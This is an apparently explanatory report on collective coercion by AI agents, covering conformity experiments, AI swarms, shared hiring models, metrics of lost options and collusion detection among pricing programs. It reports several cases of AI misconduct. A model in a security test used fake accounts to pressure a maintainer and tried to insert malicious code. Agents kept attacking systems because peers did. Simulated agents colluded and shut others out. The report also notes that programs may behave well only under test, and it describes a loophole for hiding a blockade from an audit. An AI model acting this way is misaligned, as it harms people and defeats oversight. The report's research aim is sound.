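Several AI agents can put pressure on what a person thinks by all telling them the same thing, and they can leave someone without a job or a loan by all refusing them. Most agents have no body, so they can't stand in a doorway or close a ramp.

### Outnumbered

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room worked for Asch, and in most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them about a third of the time. Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the test in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), with three small humanoid robots in place of Asch's helpers.

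Sixty adults took part: 20 alone, 20 with three people and 20 with three robots. In rounds where the three people deliberately gave wrong answers, a participant's odds of answering correctly fell to about a fifth of the odds for someone sitting alone. The robots had no measurable effect, though groups of 20 are too small to rule out a slight one. The robots were also only 58 centimetres tall, so they may not have been very intimidating.

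Children aged seven to nine did give in. The 22 who sat with the robots made more mistakes than the 21 who sat alone, but only in rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. There were only two wrong answers, so about half would have matched by chance. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the children may have been deferring to the adult who ran the test, though the difference might not matter to a company that wanted to influence children through robots.

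Adults are less resistant to chatbots. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. They presented the same arguments in the same order however many there were, so only the number of apparent speakers changed.

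Participants moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale when three chatbots opposed them, but 0.16 points away from it when only one did. That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a short chat. But when Song, Tan and colleagues looked at the topics separately, the number of chatbots affected opinions on video games but not on self-driving cars. Five chatbots didn't shift opinions significantly more than one, perhaps because some people resisted when they felt pressured.

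The share of participants whose comments mentioned feeling pushed rose from 3% with one chatbot to 12% with three and 20% with five. One person compared the five to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". The chatbot hosting the discussion had pointed out that the others all agreed, which probably added to the pressure. But participants didn't treat the group as better informed than a single chatbot.

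### When all the advisers agree

People react differently when a question has a right answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba asked people to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. Participants gave an answer, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and could then change it. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

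The number of advisers made little difference to how often people followed them, but agreement among the advisers made a large one. With five advisers, participants who had started out disagreeing with the majority switched to its answer this often:

| Prediction | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
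| Second date | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Some of this is reasonable, because advisers tend to agree on easier cases, where people are also more likely to notice their own mistakes. But people also followed unanimous advisers who were wrong. On the income question with three advisers, participants who had the right answer kept it 60% of the time when two advisers were wrong, but only 21% of the time when all three were wrong.

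They hardly felt any pressure while doing so, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the chatbot debate, people had felt pressure without thinking the group knew more. Here they probably took agreement as evidence, which is reasonable if the advisers reached their answers separately. But five copies of one program that agree give about as much evidence as one copy, and a person reading their advice may have no way of knowing they are copies.

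An agent can also pressure a person by pretending to be another target of the same persuasion. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had a chatbot urge 480 people to eat better. For three quarters of them, a second chatbot played a fellow listener and either began to agree halfway through or never agreed. Among participants who had first had a friendly chat with the second chatbot, attitudes moved 0.63 points further on a five-point scale when it agreed than when it did not.

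Most of that difference came from the holdout. Compared with having no companion, a holdout reduced the change by 0.36 points, while a convert increased it by about 0.27, which wasn't statistically significant. A convert that skipped the friendly chat added nothing. So a planted sceptic may be at least as useful to a manipulator as a planted enthusiast. All these figures are based on eating intentions that people reported minutes after the conversation.

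These experiments took no options away from participants, who could disagree with every machine and still collect their payment. This kind of pressure becomes coercive when people who hold out have to give up something that matters, such as their profession or their place in a public debate.

### Crowds that don't exist

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes how many AI agents might pressure or shut out one person. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can operate across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of such personas. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same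 thing at the same time, but these personas would look like strangers who happened to agree.

Most of this is forecast, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims". What they report as already observed is more modest. In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Deepfakes circulated in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that language models will learn from them.

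More recent evidence doesn't change this much. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge and AI producing content in volume. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detected loss of credibility.

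Harassment is the forecast that comes closest to coercion. Thousands of fake personas could criticise a journalist, each in its own words, and adjust to her replies. She may withdraw from public life before anyone realises that her critics aren't real. Many of the messages would be no worse than rude on their own, but most large platforms forbid fake identities, so the accounts would still be breaking a rule.

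A real person has already faced a small version of this pressure. In 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had set up. The institute says no harm resulted.

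The maintainer faced real pressure from apparent numbers, but the malicious code and the fake accounts were violations in themselves.

Many agents could pressure one person even if each did only what is permitted. Suppose fifty real users want the same change to a piece of free software, and each has an assistant that sends the maintainer an honest, polite reminder every Monday. The maintainer gets fifty reminders a week and may accept a change they think is a bad idea to stop the reminders.

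### One model, many refusals

Suppose three banks each turn down 20% of loan applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three turn down the same person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 people in every 1,000. If all three run the same model on the same data, they turn down the same people, and the figure rises to 200 in every 1,000. Each bank's rejection rate is 20% either way, so a regulator who looked only at those rates would see no difference.

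Applying to more banks also stops helping when they all run the same model. With ten such banks, one applicant in five would still be rejected by all of them, compared with about one in ten million if the banks decided independently.

Banks that use the same software can shut out an applicant without intending to, or even knowing what software the others use. Any one bank could still help the applicant by deciding differently, as in version A of the doorway example. Because nobody is demanding anything from the applicant, this is collective coercion only in the broad sense, and only if the baseline is a market in which each bank judges for itself.

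*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a man who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa calls this "algorithmic blackballing".

Different products can fail the same people too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems for each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, reading facial expressions and judging the tone of a text. On one set of recordings, the three speech systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

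The same was true of all 11 datasets. If the systems failed independently, multiplying their published error rates would give the rate of joint failure. The actual rate was about three times that in the dataset with the smallest gap, and more than a hundred times that in two others. Some cases may be harder for any software, which would also produce joint failures. But Toups and colleagues themselves had no trouble with a sample of the faces that every system got wrong.

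Competition did little to help. When one system improved, only about 10% of the improvement was on cases that both its rivals got wrong, although those made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. Human judgements aren't necessarily more varied either. On a set of skin images, dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did.

### Ten applications, no recommendation

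Those tests used stored data, so they didn't affect anyone's job. The best evidence on real applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses four years of records from the screening company pymetrics, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits like risk-taking and processing speed. A model then compares their play with that of people already doing the job, and employers typically reject anyone it doesn't recommend.

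Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation for any of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If rejections had been independent at that rate, only about 0.02% of these people (0.418¹⁰) would have been rejected for all ten jobs. This comparison is rough because rejection rates vary widely between jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues also found that more people were rejected for every job than chance would explain. They calculate that applicants would need to apply for 25 jobs to reduce the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

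Part of the explanation is that in 42 cases more than one company used the same model, so a rejection at one was automatically a rejection at the others. Pymetrics also reused people's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers for most of a year.

It is less certain that human recruiters would have done better. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, where the rejections looked almost perfectly independent. But those applicants were fictitious, and fictitious applicants probably differ from one another less than real ones do. A weak candidate can be rejected by many human recruiters too. The records also don't show whether the people pymetrics rejected would have done the jobs well.

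No one was shut out completely, either. In a simulation that entered every applicant for all 1,746 jobs, each was recommended for at least one. This is only somewhat reassuring, because with so many jobs, that recommendation could be for one of little use to the applicant, such as a job at a Sydney bank for a warehouse worker in Ohio.

Language models could spread the problem to employers that don't share a vendor. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which several language models screened job applicants and some applicants were rejected by every model. It also argues that the models' biases overlap, which makes some people more likely than others to be rejected by all of them.

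A reasonable objection to this concern is that some exclusion is unavoidable. If ten people apply for six jobs, four will go without, whatever software the employers use. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* therefore adds a condition: the people a shared model excludes can fairly object to it if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion instead of just moving it to others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

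But overall welfare can look fine while the same four people miss out on work every year. If the software were more varied, different people would miss out each time, and going a few months without work is much easier to bear than going a whole career.

### Agents that gang up on another agent

Agents that interact can form alliances, whereas banks that share a model may never interact. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of language-model agents in 15 kinds of simulated situation to see which harmful behaviors of human groups would appear without instruction.

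In the case closest to exclusion, agents A, B and C queue in that order for a single processor. Each has a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time are cheap, which is enough for two whole jobs. After that, the price is five times as high and no agent can afford another stage. An agent that finishes a stage may move one other agent to the front of the queue.

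In four of six trials, A finished its first stage and moved C ahead of B. A never helped B. C often returned the favour, and in one log it explained why: "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." When these favours were free, A and C tended to use up all 20 cheap hours between them, and B couldn't finish.

Every move was within the rules, the moves depended on one another, and B lost its access. If B had been running the job for a person, that person would have been shut out too. But the set-up made some queue-jumping almost unavoidable. If everyone had waited their turn, the three first stages would have taken 18 of the cheap hours and nobody could have finished, whereas the alliance completed two jobs.

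Three seller agents kept prices high or raised them together in 4 of 15 runs. In 9 of 18 trials, agents dividing up a project failed to cover all the necessary tasks within five rounds because they tended to avoid the unrewarding ones. In group discussions, a majority could win over a moderator who initially disagreed, and agents abandoned plans that met the required standards once an authority preferred something else. With so few runs, the counts are a poor guide to how often any of this would happen elsewhere.

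Agents have followed the crowd in at least one real case. Anderson reports that when a group of OpenAI agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, one of them gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue, though the agents had probably begun to misbehave before they found one another. The same tendency would matter to anyone whose application was reviewed by a committee of agents, because a lone agent on their side might soon give in to the others.

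Telling the agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion often did not stop them. In the processor queue, charging $80 to move another agent forward worked better. With the fee, the alliance lasted only until A had finished its own job, and fewer trials ended with an agent shut out.

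## How can the loss of options be measured?

One way to measure a loss of options is to compare the number of actions a person can take now with the number they could have taken if somebody else had behaved differently. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* turned this idea into a score for people, robots and vehicles that share a space. A version for groups followed in February 2026.

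### Scoring one agent

Let *n* be the number of moves the person has now. To score an agent, replace its action with its expected behaviour, leave everyone else's actions as they are, and count the person's moves again. If the new count is *m*, the agent's score is

(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *ε*)

where *ε* is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the agent has taken away every move the person would otherwise have had, and 0 means that it has made no difference. If the score is negative, the agent has left the person with more moves than expected.

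The 2023 paper gives the example of two cars on a short one-lane road. The left-hand car has four possible moves if the right-hand car stays where it is. If the right-hand car moves one step closer, the left-hand car has three moves, so the right-hand car's score is (4 − 3)/4, or 0.25. If the right-hand car moves one step away, the left-hand car has five moves and the score is −0.25.

Both scores assume that we expected the right-hand car to stand still. If cars on this road normally move one step to the right, the step away is what we expected and scores 0. If they normally move two steps, the left-hand car would have had six moves, and the same step, which leaves it five, scores (6 − 5)/6, or 0.17. The step therefore counts as making room if we expected the car to stand still, but as getting in the way if we expected it to move two steps. Expected behaviour is a baseline for a single agent,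 so people can dispute it like any other baseline.

### Back to the doorways

Suppose we expect the robots in the doorway example to keep clear of the doors, and we count only the person's ways out of the room. In version A the person has none. If any one of the three robots kept clear, the person would have one, so each robot scores (1 − 0)/(1 + *ε*), or about 1.

In version B, if one robot keeps clear, its partner still blocks the doorway. The person has no way out whether or not that robot keeps clear, so it scores 0. The same is true of all six robots, so by this measure none of them has taken any options from the person, even though the person can't leave the room.

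The group version solves this by replacing several agents at once. The formula stays the same, but *m* is now the number of moves the person would have if every member of the group did what we expect. The two robots in the north doorway together score about 1. George and colleagues call this coupled influence, meaning that each member scores 0 alone but the group scores more than 0. A robot in version A scores more than 0 by itself, so it has solo influence.

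An agent can also have mediated influence, which means that it scores 0 alone but raises the score of a group that already scores above 0. Suppose a person is at the closed end of a corridor, with one robot two steps away and another four steps away. The person has two moves, staying put or taking one step. Without the near robot, they could also take two or three steps, for a total of four moves, so the near robot scores (4 − 2)/4, or 0.5. Removing only the far robot changes nothing, because the near one is still in the way, so the far robot scores 0. Without either robot, the person would have five moves, so the pair scores (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6, which is higher than the near robot's score alone.

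A high score doesn't show how much freedom the person would regain. In version B, moving the pair from the north doorway opens one exit, and moving all six robots opens three. Both groups score about 1, the maximum, because the person has no exits now and the formula counts that as a total loss in either case. An inspector who wants to know which robots to move should also look at how many exits each move would open.

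The score also depends on which moves we count, because it weights them all equally. If we include fourteen places the person can walk to inside the room, a robot in version A takes away only one move in fifteen and scores 0.07. All three robots together score 0.18, which is low for locking someone in a room.

### Finding the groups

An inspector may not know which agents to group together. A ring of 21 robots contains about two million possible groups, so testing them all would be slow. George and colleagues use an algorithm that tests small groups first and sorts the agents into tiers:

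1. Set aside every agent with a negative score.
2. Test the remaining agents one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and so on. Whenever an agent or group scores more than 0, put it in the top tier and leave its members out of later tests.
3. Replace everyone in the top tier with their expected behaviour, and search the remaining agents for any that raise the score further. These form the next tier.
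4. Repeat until a search finds nobody.

The algorithm puts three single robots in the top tier in version A and three pairs there in version B. In the corridor, the near robot is in the top tier and the far one is in the next. A robot charging in the corner is never in a tier. The tiers rank influence but don't divide the harm into shares. George and colleagues suggest using Shapley values for that.

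Setting aside agents with negative scores saves time but leaves a loophole. Suppose a robot is standing in the north doorway, and a single passage leads to both the east and west doors. The robot moves from the doorway into the passage, where a second robot joins it. The person had two exits and now has only the north door. If we expected both robots to stay where they were, the pair scores (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. But the first robot's own score is negative, because its move opened the north door while the second robot would have blocked the passage anyway, so the algorithm sets it aside. The second robot scores 0 alone, so the search finds neither robot. An operator who knew this could hide a blockade by having each robot also free up an option for the person.

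### What the simulations found

George and colleagues first applied the group score to the simulated robot that crosses the path of some pedestrians. Individual scores showed the robot restricting three of the seven pedestrians, while the tiers showed that it contributed to restricting all seven.

George and colleagues then simulated eight agents at an intersection, with 250 cases in each of three scenarios. In the first, the agents started in random places and crossed aggressively. In the second, they started on the left, crossed gently to the right and then slowed down. In the third, they started on the left and moved at random. For each agent, the researchers used the tiers to count how many others were restricting it, then subtracted the number that individual scores had already identified.

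This difference was usually largest when agents crossed aggressively and smallest when they moved at random. It also shrank as the other agents got farther away. An inspector who relies on individual scores will therefore miss the most in a tight crowd, where people are most likely to get stuck. The effect of how the agents moved is less clear than the effect of distance, because the aggressive agents also started in different places.

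The simulations show that the score can detect group effects. But the simulated agents followed fixed policies and didn't learn or adapt to one another, so the results don't show how often real fleets would produce these effects.

### Beyond the grid

The grid score covers a single moment and doesn't reflect how the agents reached their positions. If the expected behaviour is standing still, as in the 2026 simulations, robots parked in the doorways would score 0 even when scored as a group.

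The score also excludes only moves that end in a collision. In the cage of six robots described earlier, the gaps are wide enough for a car, so the score still counts many moves as available to someone too frightened to approach a robot.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) replaces the grid with continuous movement. Each action is an acceleration, and the score compares areas on a chart of possible accelerations instead of counting moves. In one example, a robot makes a U-turn in front of a pedestrian and shrinks the pedestrian's area of collision-free accelerations by 30%, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down to make room and scores −0.1.

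Slowing down doesn't always help, though. In another case, an agent crossing someone's path scores 0.1 if it slows down and −0.2 if it speeds up, because a slower agent stays in the way for longer. A fleet of vehicles that slow down out of caution could therefore take away more options than a fleet that speeds up.

The continuous version scores only individuals, so it has the same problem with version B. When two agents close in on someone standing between them, that person has no safe move left, yet both agents score 0. The method also measures the options a person has left as a share of those they would have if everyone else behaved as expected. In the two-agent case this share is 0, which does show that something is wrong. In version B it would also be 0, and would rise to a third if the pair in the north doorway moved. The share measures how badly off the person is but does not identify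 who should move.

The 2025 paper allows other definitions of a feasible action, such as one that rules out near-collisions or breaches of traffic rules. Ruling out near-collisions would help with the case of the frightened person in the cage, but someone would have to decide what distance counts as too close.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's choices can affect what happens next. It dates from 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it as the capacity of a communication channel. The person's action *A* is the signal that goes in, and the state *S* that they later observe is what comes out. Empowerment is the largest possible value, over all ways of choosing actions, of

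I(*A*; *S*)

which is the number of bits of information that the later state carries about the action. If every action has a certain result, this is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about.

Suppose we record only which room the person ends up in. With three open doors there are four outcomes, including staying put, so empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With one open door it is 1 bit. If the person is trapped, there is only one outcome and empowerment is 0. Unlike the group score, it distinguishes one open door from three:

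| Robots that keep clear in version B | Exits | Group score | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Both in one doorway | 1 | About 1 | 1 bit |
| All six | 3 | About 1 | 2 bits |

Measuring empowerment doesn't show who is responsible for a loss of options. To find out, an inspector still has to replace agents' actual behaviour with their expected behaviour, and in version B has to do this for groups of agents at once.

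Empowerment measures how many different outcomes a person can bring about. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of someone with 100 available actions that all have the same effect. That person's empowerment is 0. If one of the actions has a different effect, empowerment rises to 1 bit, however many redundant actions there are. A simpler measure that assumes people choose actions at random would give less than a tenth of a bit, because they would rarely choose the one that differs.

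The result still depends on which differences between outcomes we record. If we also record where the person is standing, and the room has 61 possible places, the open doors bring the total to 64 outcomes, or 6 bits. Trapping the person lowers this only to 5.93 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the term "sensor" for the choice of which parts of the future state count. A sensor that records only which room the person is in suits someone who wants to leave.

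*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a poorly chosen measure can favour options that don't help a person reach their goals. In its example, a person has four possible goals, three steps in which to act, and seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. The person's empowerment is 9 bits if a robot lets the switches work but blocks every goal, and 3.7 bits if it freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. A robot choosing between the two to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore leave the switches working and block the goals.

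One alternative measure starts from a list of goals. It combines estimates of how likely the person would be to achieve each goal if they tried. The switches would add nothing to this measure, but someone has to write the list, and goals missing from it don't count.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

Some researchers want AI assistants to increase people's empowerment, because an assistant could then help without guessing what its user wants. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this approach by training simulated assistants to empower a user in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander.

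In one layout, the user started trapped in a corner. The assistant made room for the user by pushing a box aside and left it where it blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway. Moving aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. In another layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do this more often as training went on, even though nobody had rewarded it for harming the bystander.

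Yang and colleagues then generated 110 variations of the hallway layout, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The variations changed only the positions of a key and a goal. The walls, the boxes and everyone's starting places stayed the same, so the high rate comes from a single floor plan, which was designed to have a bottleneck.

Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 variations and didn't change it significantly in the rest. But the user achieved their goal less often.

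A sum can also rise while one person loses all choice. If an assistant gives one person 3 more bits and takes away another's last bit, the total rises by 2. The 2025 paper by George and colleagues considers a similar problem for a robot moving through a crowd. The robot can minimise either its average score across everyone it affects or its score for the person it restricts most, and the two rules can select different moves. The second rule is safer for preventing coercion, because someone left with no choice gains nothing from other people's extra freedom.

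These experiments involve one assistant rather than a group, and the people are simulated and move around a grid. Yang and colleagues leave non-spatial settings for future work.

### Prices and services

Neither formula requires physical space, and Salge and colleagues say empowerment could cover money in a bank account. But to apply the formulas to shops or banks, an inspector has to decide what counts as an option and how each firm should have behaved.

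In the earlier example of two shops, the competitive price was 4 and the price that maximised their joint profit was 5.5. Suppose both charge 5.5. A customer with 5 to spend is excluded but could buy if either shop charged 4, so each shop scores about 1. A customer with 6 to spend could buy from either shop at 4 or 5.5, so both shops score 0, and the count misses the 1.5 that this customer overpays.

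An inspector could also count the different things the customer can buy with the money left over, which is 0.5 after paying the high price and 2 after paying the competitive one. But then the score depends on how finely the inspector divides the alternatives. Overcharging would look much worse in a town where the corner shop sells forty flavours of crisps than in one where it sells two.

Expected behaviour is also harder to set for a shop than for a robot. In the 2025 paper, it doesn't depend on what other agents are doing at that moment, but a shop's best price depends on its rival's price. A shop whose rival charges 5.5 would earn the most that week by charging 4.375, not 4, so an inspector has to choose which price to treat as expected. A score for a single moment also leaves out the rival's reaction the following week, which is what keeps prices high in tacit collusion.

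To measure someone's access to services, an inspector can count the banks that would lend to them or the employers that would interview them. Measuring the loss of access also requires a baseline. If three banks use the same model and all reject an applicant, the inspector has to estimate how many would have lent if each had judged the applicant independently. Simulating the decision a bank would have made with software it never bought is much harder than simulating a robot rolling out of a doorway.

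Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial way round this, using records of what people sought and what they got. Let *P* be the share of people who got what they sought, and *q* the share who would have got it if the outcome had nothing to do with what they wanted. Then

*P* log₂(*P*/*q*) + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(1 − *q*))

is a lower limit, in bits, on how much the outcomes reveal about what people wanted. If people seek ten services equally often and each person gets one on average, *q* is 0.1. When 80% get the one they sought, the limit is 1.97 bits. When only 10% do, it is 0.

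The figure is useful only alongside the success rate, because it rises again to 0.15 bits if everyone gets a service but never the one they sought. The success rate is an average, so, like the banks' rejection rates, it can't show whether the same people fail every time. Finding that out requires tracking each person from one provider to the next, which the pymetrics hiring records made possible.

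## How can coordination be detected when every action looks normal?

If a robot stands in each of the room's three doorways, the person inside has no way out. That doesn't prove coordination, because three robots choosing doors at random would cover all three two times in nine. An investigator can test whether the robots block every door more often than independent robots would. If they do it five evenings in a row, chance is a poor explanation, since random choices would produce that run about once in 1,850 tries. The investigator can also test whether the robots react to each other in a way that keeps the doors blocked, by moving one aside and seeing whether another takes its place.

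Either test can mislead. Robots that return every evening to chargers in the doorways would block all the doors without reacting to one another. Economists have done the most to develop both tests, which they use to look for collusion between pricing programs.

### Why a high price proves little

Researchers use "algorithmic collusion" in a broad and a narrow sense. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the broad sense, which covers any prices above the competitive level. The narrow sense also requires that firms' strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for abandoning it. Cho and Williams (2024) quote this definition from the economist Joseph Harrington in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*.

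The narrow sense can be written as an inequality. Let *V*(*s*) be the long-run profit a seller earns from strategy *s* while its rivals keep to their own strategies. The sellers collude if prices are above the competitive level and, for every seller,

*V*(current strategy) ≥ *V*(any other strategy)

because of how the rivals would react to a change.

A high price doesn't prove that sellers are colluding. In the earlier example of two shops, the competitive price is 4 when each unit costs 1, so if both shops charge 5.5, they may be colluding. But if each unit costs them 3.25, the competitive price is 5.5, and an outsider who doesn't know their costs can't tell which is the case.

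The shops may also have misjudged their customers. Suppose each assumes that its sales depend only on its own price, and both happen to try new prices in the same weeks. When both raise their prices by 1, each loses one unit of sales instead of the two it would lose by acting alone. Each shop therefore underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price, and its calculations lead it to charge 5.5, the monopoly price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies errors of this kind. Cho and Williams's model rules out every channel for collusion, yet prices still repeatedly reach collusive levels.

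In a 2022 paper, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined whether Q-learning programs pose a practical risk of cartels. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026), which summarises the 2026 journal version, they found that these programs learn to collude too slowly to matter to a firm, and that a firm could earn more by switching to another pricing rule. To collude, the programs also have to start at the same moment, with the same settings and the same list of prices. The researchers think that so much synchronisation would itself suggest an explicit agreement. A useful test therefore has to cover whether firms would plausibly choose and keep the programs, as well as what the programs do in a simulation.

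### Screening prices and refusals

A screen searches records for patterns that independent decisions would rarely produce. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, suggest looking for prices that stay above the competitive level, or for margins that are higher where fewer firms compete. The comparison of German petrol stations before and after they adopted pricing software works similarly. For refusals, an investigator can check whether more applicants are rejected by every bank than independent decisions would explain.

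These methods need data on the whole market. A price screen also needs an estimate of costs, and a screen of refusals needs records that track each applicant across banks. Even then, as Lee and Park point out, a screen may not show which seller is responsible.

Anything that affects all the sellers at once can cause a false alarm. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more on weekdays because they know when business travellers come. A rule against prices that move together would forbid the hotels to respond to demand.

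Hartline and colleagues also describe a more careful screen, which Sylvain Chassang and three co-authors applied to real procurement auctions. It tests whether any beliefs competing firms could hold about their rivals would explain the bids. The screen allows a firm's costs to change from one auction to the next, but it requires every firm's bidding history.

### Forcing a price cut

In a deviation test, which examines strategy directly, the investigator lets two pricing programs run until their prices settle, then forces one to cut its price for a single round and records how the other responds. If the rival also cuts its price, both prices later recover, and the first cut has lost money, the response looks like punishment. Economists have relied on this pattern since the Q-learning experiments of 2020.

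Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, 2026) repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs, with learning switched off after training, and found the same pattern. After the forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

They then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, and the rival's price usually fell just as it had after a cut. In 914 pairs, prices eventually returned to the same place from all 225 possible combinations of last-round prices. Prices would have returned after any disturbance, so their return is no evidence that the programs were enforcing anything.

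Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's result on the inequality above is the most damaging. They calculated the best possible strategy against each program and found that it would raise profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by changing its behaviour. The forced price cut lost money because it was a poor choice of deviation, and the programs kept prices high because they never tried a better one.

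A thorough test therefore has to check every deviation. An investigator can do this for a small program by reading its whole table of responses, but it is much harder for a large one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired programs that had learned separately, and the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. What the programs had learned mostly worked only with their original partners.

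Other learning methods may produce real punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern method, and in 36% of its simulations punishment made one-round deviations unprofitable. In the rest, a seller could typically gain only hundredths of a percent by deviating. So Q-learning's failure to meet the narrow definition doesn't show that pricing programs in general fail to meet it.

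To run a deviation test, an investigator needs a working copy of each program, or the power to set a seller's price in a live market. Checking only whether a program uses its rivals' prices might be easier, but it can miss collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can sustain high prices without responding to their rivals, by learning to punish themselves after a price cut. A test for punishment would also tend to miss the language models described earlier, because they often ignored a rival's price cut and kept prices high through inertia.

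A program could also behave well only during tests. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars passed emissions tests they would have failed on the road.

### Auditing a seller's own record

Hartline and colleagues propose to test whether a seller is competing, instead of looking for signs that it is colluding. In their framework, a seller is not colluding if it charges roughly the price that earns it the most, given what its rivals are charging. The auditor takes each price *p* that the seller has used and asks how much more it would have earned by charging some other price *p*′ in the same rounds. With unit cost *c* and sales *x*, the gain in one round is

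(*p*′ − *c*) × *x*(*p*′) − (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*)

The seller's calibrated regret is how much more it would have earned per round, on average, if it had replaced each price it charged with the best alternative to that price. An honest program may have high regret while it is learning, but its regret should shrink towards zero.

If both shops in the example charge 5.5, either could have earned 2.53 more a week by cutting its price to 4.375. Each shop's regret is therefore 2.53 a week for as long as prices stay the same. At the competitive price of 4, regret is zero. The audit ignores how the rival would react next week because it is meant to detect sellers that avoid undercutting rivals for fear of retaliation.

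The auditor replaces each price separately because a weaker test, which replaces them all with a single price, can miss ways the seller could have earned more. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would have earned it more, so it would pass the weaker test. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret measures this gain.

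The audit needs only one seller's records, so it can work even when the seller's rivals won't cooperate. For every round, the records must include the price, the sales, and the probability that the program would choose each possible price. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices. If the program charges a price of 4 in one round out of fifty, the auditor has to count each of those rounds as fifty.

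This takes a great deal of data. The number of rounds that Hartline and colleagues' formula requires is

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/*α*) × (*kP*/*ε*)² × (1/*π* + 1)²

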